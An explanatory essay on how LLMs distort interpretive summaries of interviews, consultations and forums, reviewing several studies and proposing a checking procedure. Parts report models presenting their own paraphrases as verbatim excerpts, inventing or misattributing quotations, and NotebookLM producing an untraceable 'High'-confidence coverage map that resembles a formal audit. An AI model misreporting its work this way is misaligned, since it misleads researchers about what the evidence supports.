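Counting hostile threads works because two careful readers can mostly agree on which ones are hostile. Many summaries contain interpretive claims that are harder to agree on, such as what worries a group of patients, what a forum's culture is like or what an essayist thinks about progress. Someone has to decide what the words mean before anyone can count or compare them, and a short excerpt often leaves out the context needed to decide.

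### What each kind of claim needs

Researchers often study interviews using thematic analysis. They read the transcripts, attach short labels called codes to passages, and group related codes into themes. A theme is a meaning that several people share, such as "newcomers feel tested before anyone helps them". "Communication with moderators" is a topic rather than a theme, because people can say opposite things about it.

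| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | Newcomers feel tested before anyone helps them | Several newcomers who describe this, and a search for newcomers who had a different experience |
| A group's outlook | Long-standing members think beginners are lazy | The views of many such members, including the quiet ones |
| A site's culture | Rudeness to beginners is normal here | How other members react when someone is rude |
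| An author's position | The essayist distrusts progress | Whole essays with their dates, and a way to tell the author's views from views the author quotes |

A hostile reply alone is weak evidence of a forum's culture. If three members object and a moderator deletes the reply, the thread is evidence of a norm against hostility, but an excerpt containing only the reply suggests that the forum tolerates it.

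### Vivid cases crowd out ordinary ones

In *LLM-TA*, Raza, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini analyse nine focus groups with 42 parents of children who have a rare heart condition, in which a coronary artery starts in the wrong place. The transcripts had a median length of 11,457 words. The software cut them into pieces of up to 1,500 words, and the model coded each piece, merged the codes into preliminary themes, then merged those into final themes. This took under ten minutes with the simpler prompts. Three researchers had earlier spent about 30 hours on the same transcripts and found 12 themes.

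One of those researchers reviewed the model's themes and found that some overstated rare, dramatic experiences. The theme "Finding relief in a diagnosis after health crises" drew heavily on cases of cardiac arrest, but most parents whose children's condition was discovered by chance had become more anxious. Another theme concerned the cost of care, which parents rarely mentioned.

How the system worked may help explain this. The model produced about one code for every 225 words. At that rate, a parent's 900-word account of a cardiac arrest would yield four codes, while another parent's 50-word account of a routine scan might yield none, so the merging step would receive more codes about the arrest. A search step could add to the imbalance, because a long, explicit account probably matches a question about diagnosis better than a passing remark.

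Automatic scores didn't reveal the problem. Raza and colleagues measured how many of the 12 human themes had a close match among the model's themes. With the simplest prompt, between nine and 12 did, depending on the measure. A match shows that the model found a similar subject, but not whether the theme describes most parents or a few.

The expert had helped write the human themes and may have preferred them for that reason. But anyone with the transcripts could check the objection about anxiety, because it concerns what the parents said.

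### Rare views and dissent disappear

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to analyse the responses. Consult generates a list of themes from all the responses to a question, officials review the list, and an LLM then assigns themes from it to each response.

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the Consult tool on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded. Six officials divided the responses among themselves and corrected the tool's choice of themes. They changed nothing in 60% of cases, and the average F1 score was 0.76 out of 1. In an earlier evaluation, two human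 reviewers chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.81.

These results are good, though the evaluators work for the team that built the tool. The officials also saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Consult did much worse with views that weren't on its list of themes. Both Consult and the officials could label a response "Other" if it gave a reason that no theme covered. Consult did so 47 times and the officials 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded people with an unlisted reason as giving none. Officials also used "Other" for general negativity and sometimes by mistake, so not every "Other" was a missing view. But they later noticed that Consult had found most of the missing themes at the start and dropped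 them when it shortened its list, before the counting began.

Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more for policy than exact counts, and they describe the two rankings as nearly identical. On the question for which they print the counts, the top two themes changed places:

| Theme | Consult's count | Officials' count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |

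A reader looking for the most common point would have received a different answer from each. The UK Government said in 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response individually. The officials in the evaluation liked that idea but wanted more confidence in the tool first.

Models also represent minority views less well when they write prose. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two policy questions from people in the US, who also indicated whether they thought theirs was a minority view. Several models then summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question. Every model's summaries represented the minority opinions less well than the other opinions. Part of that gap may be fair, because a short summary has less room for a rare view, but it could still describe the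 view in one sentence and include the number of people who hold it.

*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, Teferra et al., 2025) compared human analysts with GPT-4o on 99 interviews with healthcare workers who had tried a stressful virtual-reality simulation. The model reached saturation, the point at which further transcripts stop producing new codes, within 10 to 20 transcripts. The human analyst reached it within 20 to 30 for common answers, but needed all 99 for scattered ones, such as what had felt realistic. The human scheme had 65 detailed codes and the model's had 22. Almost any new remark fits an existing code when the codes are broad, so reading more transcripts doesn't help, and early saturation is weak evidence that the codes capture what all the interviewees said.

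The team then compared the excerpts each method picked from 20 of the interviews. One version of the model worked from the prompt alone, while the other could also look up passages from a standard guide to thematic analysis.

| | Humans | Plain version | Version with the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts picked | 428 | 417 | 251 |
| Human excerpts also found | | 238 (56%) | 124 (29%) |
| Average length in words | 50 | 22 | 18 |
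| Themes | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Neither version found the other 190 human excerpts (44%). The plain version missed 190 in total, so the version with the guide found none that the plain version missed. In 68 of its 251 cases, the version with the guide presented its own summaries as excerpts. A third of the human themes had no counterpart in either version's output.

The human selection isn't a perfect standard, and some of the 88 excerpts that only the plain version picked may be worth having. The model dates from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the comparison does show that a guide to the method doesn't replace finding the evidence.

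### Irony and replies lose their context

On a forum, "Well done, genius" can be an insult or a joke between friends, and the post it replies to usually shows which. Ernst and Treude (2026), in *GenAI Is No Silver Bullet for Qualitative Research in Software Engineering*, point out that analysts often need traces of people, objects or routines outside an excerpt to understand what is going on in it. Essays present the same difficulty. When an author spends a page setting out an opponent's view before rejecting it, an LLM given only an excerpt from that page can attribute the view to the author.

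*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, 2026) reviewed 42 studies, most of which used some version of ChatGPT. Six used a model to get an overview of the material, and four of these reported that it mostly gave surface-level descriptions and missed irony, emotional tone or context. Of five studies that had a model pick out quotations, four found that it had invented, paraphrased or misattributed some of them.

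The review also reports that models and people agreed on more than 80% of descriptive themes but only about 30% of culturally nuanced ones. The 30% comes from a single study that used ChatGPT-4 to analyse Japanese interviews, so it illustrates the difficulty but isn't a general rate.

Short excerpts also make it harder to tell who is speaking. In the virtual-reality study, the human excerpts often included the interviewer's questions and interruptions, while the model's mostly left them out. Eleven of the plain version's excerpts contained only the interviewer's words. A summary that cited one of them could present the interviewer's question as a participant's opinion.

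### Several voices merge into one

In *Technological reflexivity in practice*, Wheeler (2026) used a survey in which more than 1,300 people aged 8 to 25 imagined the life of "Alex" in 2050. She gave ChatGPT 50 complete responses and asked it to sort them into types. One type was the "Burdened Fixer", who must repair the damage left by earlier generations, especially to the environment.

Some of the responses fit the description, such as that of a 17-year-old who wrote that Alex worries about climate change and thinks people today should do more for the planet. But the type also included a 12-year-old whose Alex flies in a hovering bed, worries about "robot demons" and thinks that people today "must have been so bored". A third respondent's Alex needed to know how to run a household because schools still didn't teach anyone about taxes. The description reads like a portrait of a person, but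 none of these three respondents gave that account, and only the 17-year-old came close.

An LLM can also replace one person's meaning with a more general one when it assigns an individual code. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support. They compared its codes with those of a researcher who specialises in disability.

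| What the student said | The model's code | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Robots might have hidden "sexism, racism, and ableism" | Concern about AI bias and discrimination | The student's word for prejudice against disabled people disappeared |
| The robot's hand movements were overwhelming "for someone who has anxiety" | Excessive hand movement overwhelming for anxious users | One account became a claim about a group |
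| The robot listened, and it would be great if it helped write an essay | Robot useful for practical tasks like emailing | A wish became a fact, the essay became email, and being listened to dropped out |

The second case is the least clear, because "someone who has anxiety" could mean the speaker or anyone with anxiety. The other two are clear losses of information, and losing "ableism" matters because the study is about disabled students.

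The first two rows come from the three pairs in which a similarity measure rated the code closest to the human one. A high similarity score can therefore hide the change that matters most to the person quoted. Across all the interviews, the grouping of remarks into themes scored 0.231 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One rater did the close reading, which covered only six remarks, so it shows what kinds of distortion occur but not how often.

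### Which systems searched and which read everything

Only one of the systems compared here, NotebookLM, picked its evidence from the material by search:

| Study | Material | What the model received |
|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | 9 focus groups | Every transcript, in pieces |
| Parkington and colleagues | 99 interviews, with excerpts from 20 | Whole transcripts. One version searched a guide to the method. |
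| Markelius and colleagues | 31 interviews | Whole transcripts, in four batches |
| Wheeler's typology | 50 survey responses | Complete responses |
| Makinson and colleagues | A public consultation | Every response |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | 1,000 opinions per question | All 1,000 |
| Baidwan | 8 interviews | Excerpts found by search |

The distortions in the first six therefore arose in coding, merging or writing. A system that also searches can make the same mistakes as well as search errors, so full coverage helps but doesn't ensure a sound interpretation.

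The last row covers a student project that Baidwan (2026) reports in *Auditing GenAI reasoning in qualitative analysis*. Baidwan uploaded eight interviews with educators about open teaching practices to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from a user's documents. Baidwan issued 12 prompts and logged 20 analytic decisions.

The tool produced its codes first and then fetched excerpts to support them, so the excerpts fitted the codes but couldn't show that the codes came from the interviews. When a passage had several plausible readings, the tool chose one without mentioning the others. For example, it coded one passage as "philosophical motivation" that could equally have been a criticism of the institution. When asked to reconsider, it acknowledged that other readings were possible.

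NotebookLM also produced a coverage map that looked like a formal audit. Baidwan couldn't verify the map because it had no stable markers for where passages were and listed confidence as "High" throughout without references. Clear criteria for each code helped. The tool then left some excerpts uncoded and explained why, but it still decided how to code ambiguous passages without comment.

The audit covers one tool and eight transcripts, with no human analysis for comparison. It is useful mainly as a warning that a table of codes, quotations and confidence ratings can look like evidence of careful reading even when nobody can trace it to the text.

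### The dispute over counting

A theme can rest on a few dramatic cases. The natural remedy is to count how many people the theme applies to, but qualitative researchers disagree about whether that makes sense.

Braun and Clarke, in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, object to a formula that calculates how many interviews a study needs from the prevalence of its rarest theme. The formula treats themes as things that already exist in the data and that more interviews will uncover. In their own approach, the researcher makes themes from the data with skill and judgement, and frequency is not the main test. A theme has to help answer the research question, and its meaning has to recur across some of the data, so a single instance is not evidence of a theme.

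They acknowledge that other researchers work differently. Some fix a list of codes, have several people apply it and check that the results agree, which naturally produces counts. Robinson's *Conducting thematic analysis on brief texts* describes a similar method for short written answers. Analysts using it also check their agreement and can report frequencies.

Others defend the use of numbers within interpretive research. Margarete Sandelowski, in *Real Qualitative Researchers Do Not Count* (2001), rejects the belief in her title. She argues that recognising a pattern involves a judgement about number, and that a count can test whether the researcher's impression is right. She also warns against counting what isn't worth counting and presenting numbers without context. Joseph Maxwell, in *Using Numbers in Qualitative Research* (2010), argues that words such as "some", "usually" and "most"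 are claims about quantity, and that simple counts make them more precise. He cautions that readers may take a count from one group as an estimate for a wider one.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Braun and Clarke discuss what makes a theme worth developing, and they are right that frequency can't decide this. If one parent in 42 describes a dangerous gap in emergency care, a hospital should hear about it. Sandelowski and Maxwell discuss what a researcher may claim about how widespread a pattern is, and such claims are hard to support without numbers.

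The sentence "Participants felt abandoned after the diagnosis" is about the participants, and like other generic sentences it leads many readers to assume that nearly all of them felt this way. An analyst who meant only that abandonment is an important idea in the interviews has to word it differently, for instance as "Some parents described the weeks after the diagnosis as abandonment". The argument that themes aren't about frequency doesn't justify a model's use of "participants felt", because that wording makes a claim about frequency.

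Counts from interviews are limited because interviewers follow the conversation and don't ask everyone the same questions. A parent who never mentions abandonment may still have felt it. "Eleven of 42 parents raised this" is a fair report, but "26% of parents felt this" implies that the other 31 would have answered no. In a focus group, a parent may also nod while another speaks, which the transcript won't show. It is safer to give separate numbers for those who said it, those who said otherwise and those who didn't address it.

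### What historians learned from keyword search

Scholars who work with old texts faced a version of this problem before LLMs. The literary scholar Ted Underwood argued in *Theorizing Research Practices We Forgot to Theorize Twenty Years Ago* (2014) that full-text search isn't neutral. In a large enough archive, a search will find examples of almost any idea, and ranking them by relevance to the query hides material that would have suggested a different one. A researcher can then mistake results that match the query for confirmation of a thesis.

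For example, someone who searches an essayist's collected works for "progress" and "decline" will find passages that connect the two, even if the essayist mostly wrote about something else.

In *The Transnational and the Text-Searchable* (2016), the historian Lara Putnam discussed what researchers no longer see when they use text search. Before digitisation, a historian looking for one event in a newspaper had to turn many pages, and in doing so learned what the paper usually covered and who read it. With text search, a historian can go straight to the relevant sentence without learning that context. They can also easily follow a person or phrase into places they know little about. Putnam saw gains in this, but also a bias towards sources that libraries have digitised.

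A historian using keyword search reads the passages and can open the page around them, but with RAG, a person reading the LLM's summary may see neither. The researcher Underwood describes also chose the search terms, whereas an agent often writes its own.

### A procedure for interpretive summaries

The steps below are for anyone checking a model's summary or writing a summary with a model's help.

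1. State what kind of claim it is. "The forum is hostile" could describe a theme in newcomers' accounts, the outlook of its members or its culture, and each needs different evidence. If the sentence names only a topic, such as "communication", it needs an actual claim before anyone can check it.

2. Read the whole document around each key excerpt. On a forum that means the thread from the first post to the last, and in an interview it includes the questions. For an author, read the full essay and note its date. An excerpt is key if the claim would fall without it, so there are usually few enough to read.

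3. Look for deviant cases, meaning people or documents that ought to fit the claim but don't. Ernst and Treude note that one such case can matter more than its number suggests, because it may expose a mistaken explanation. If a newcomer with a badly worded question got a warm welcome, "members attack badly worded questions" needs changing, even if 20 other threads agree with it. The change may be a condition, such as the board or the time of year.

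4. Count voices and not passages. A parent who returns to the same night in four passages is one voice. Keep a list with one row per person, and mark whether each said it, said otherwise or didn't address it. Where the material is too large to list everyone, a random sample will do.

5. Keep disagreement visible until the end. Record each person's view before anyone merges the views, and give the writer the split as well as the majority position. A search that aims for the spread of opinion can help to find the dissenters in the first place.

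6. Ask someone who knows the material to object. Give that person the claims with their excerpts, and ask which claims are out of proportion and who in the group would reject them. The expert in the heart study also knew something that the transcripts didn't contain. Parents wanted more information partly because doctors lack good evidence on how to manage the condition, so clearer explanations alone wouldn't have met the need.

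The last step is the hardest to automate. A model that only compares themes for similarity would have passed the theme about relief.

### Recording each view before merging

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, built a system around the idea in step 5 and tested it on film reviews. About 40% of the films had critics who flatly disagreed on at least one aspect. The system works in three stages:

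1. An LLM turns each review into a short list of opinions on seven aspects, such as "pacing: negative".
2. A formula finds the overall description with the smallest total distance from all the critics' lists.
3. An LLM puts each merged opinion into words and joins the results into a paragraph. It doesn't decide which views to include.

A judge model scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they showed disagreement between critics. The comparison method, Fusion-of-N, gave a model all the reviews and had it combine them as it wrote. Merging the opinions first, with the rest of Fusion-of-N unchanged, raised the score of LLaMA-3B, a very small model, from 1.18 to 6.55 and lowered GPT-5's from 6.66 to 5.35. Merging first therefore helps weak models, but a strong one may do better with the reviews themselves.

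The formula can also remove the disagreement it is meant to preserve. Suppose that seven of ten forum members think the moderators are fair, scored 1, and three think they are unfair, scored 0. For a merged score v between 0 and 1, adding up the distances gives:

7 × (1 − v) + 3 × v = 7 − 4v

This total is smallest when v is 1, so the merged opinion is "fair" and omits the three dissenters' view. With five members on each side, the total is 5 whatever v is, and averaging the tied answers gives 0.5, or "mixed". In this simplest version, the merged opinion reflects dissent only when the two sides are equal.

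The most useful part for other summaries is the first stage, which produces one record per person. A writer who receives "moderators: seven fair, three unfair" rather than just "fair" can report both views. Opinions about films are easier to sort into positive and negative than a parent's account of a diagnosis is. For interviews, each record should keep the person's own words next to the label, so that "ableism" doesn't become "discrimination".

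### From excerpt to corrected theme

The heart study's theme about relief shows how the steps work together. The excerpt here is invented, but the theme and the expert's objection are real.

A parent whose child survived a cardiac arrest is quoted as saying, "After that night, just having a name for it was a relief." The model labelled the excerpt with the theme "Finding relief in a diagnosis after health crises". In a summary for a hospital, that theme could easily become "Parents felt relieved when they received a diagnosis".

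That sentence describes the outlook of the parents as a group, so one parent's relief can't support it. In the full transcript, this parent's relief came after they had already seen the worst happen and the diagnosis had explained it.

The deviant cases are parents who received the same diagnosis without a crisis. Doctors had found the condition by chance in a child who seemed healthy, and most of these parents became more anxious. These cases show that what the diagnosis meant to parents depended on how they came to receive it. This is a better theme than relief because it explains both reactions.

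The corrected version reads: "What the diagnosis meant to parents depended on how it came. Some whose child had survived a cardiac arrest described relief at having an explanation. Most whose child's condition came to light by chance described more anxiety." The final report should add how many parents were in each group, how many spoke about their reaction, and how many reacted differently from the rest of their group.

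The correction also changes what a hospital might do. A hospital that read only the first version might conclude that a diagnosis is good news and needs little follow-up, while the corrected version would alert it to families who left a routine appointment with a new fear.
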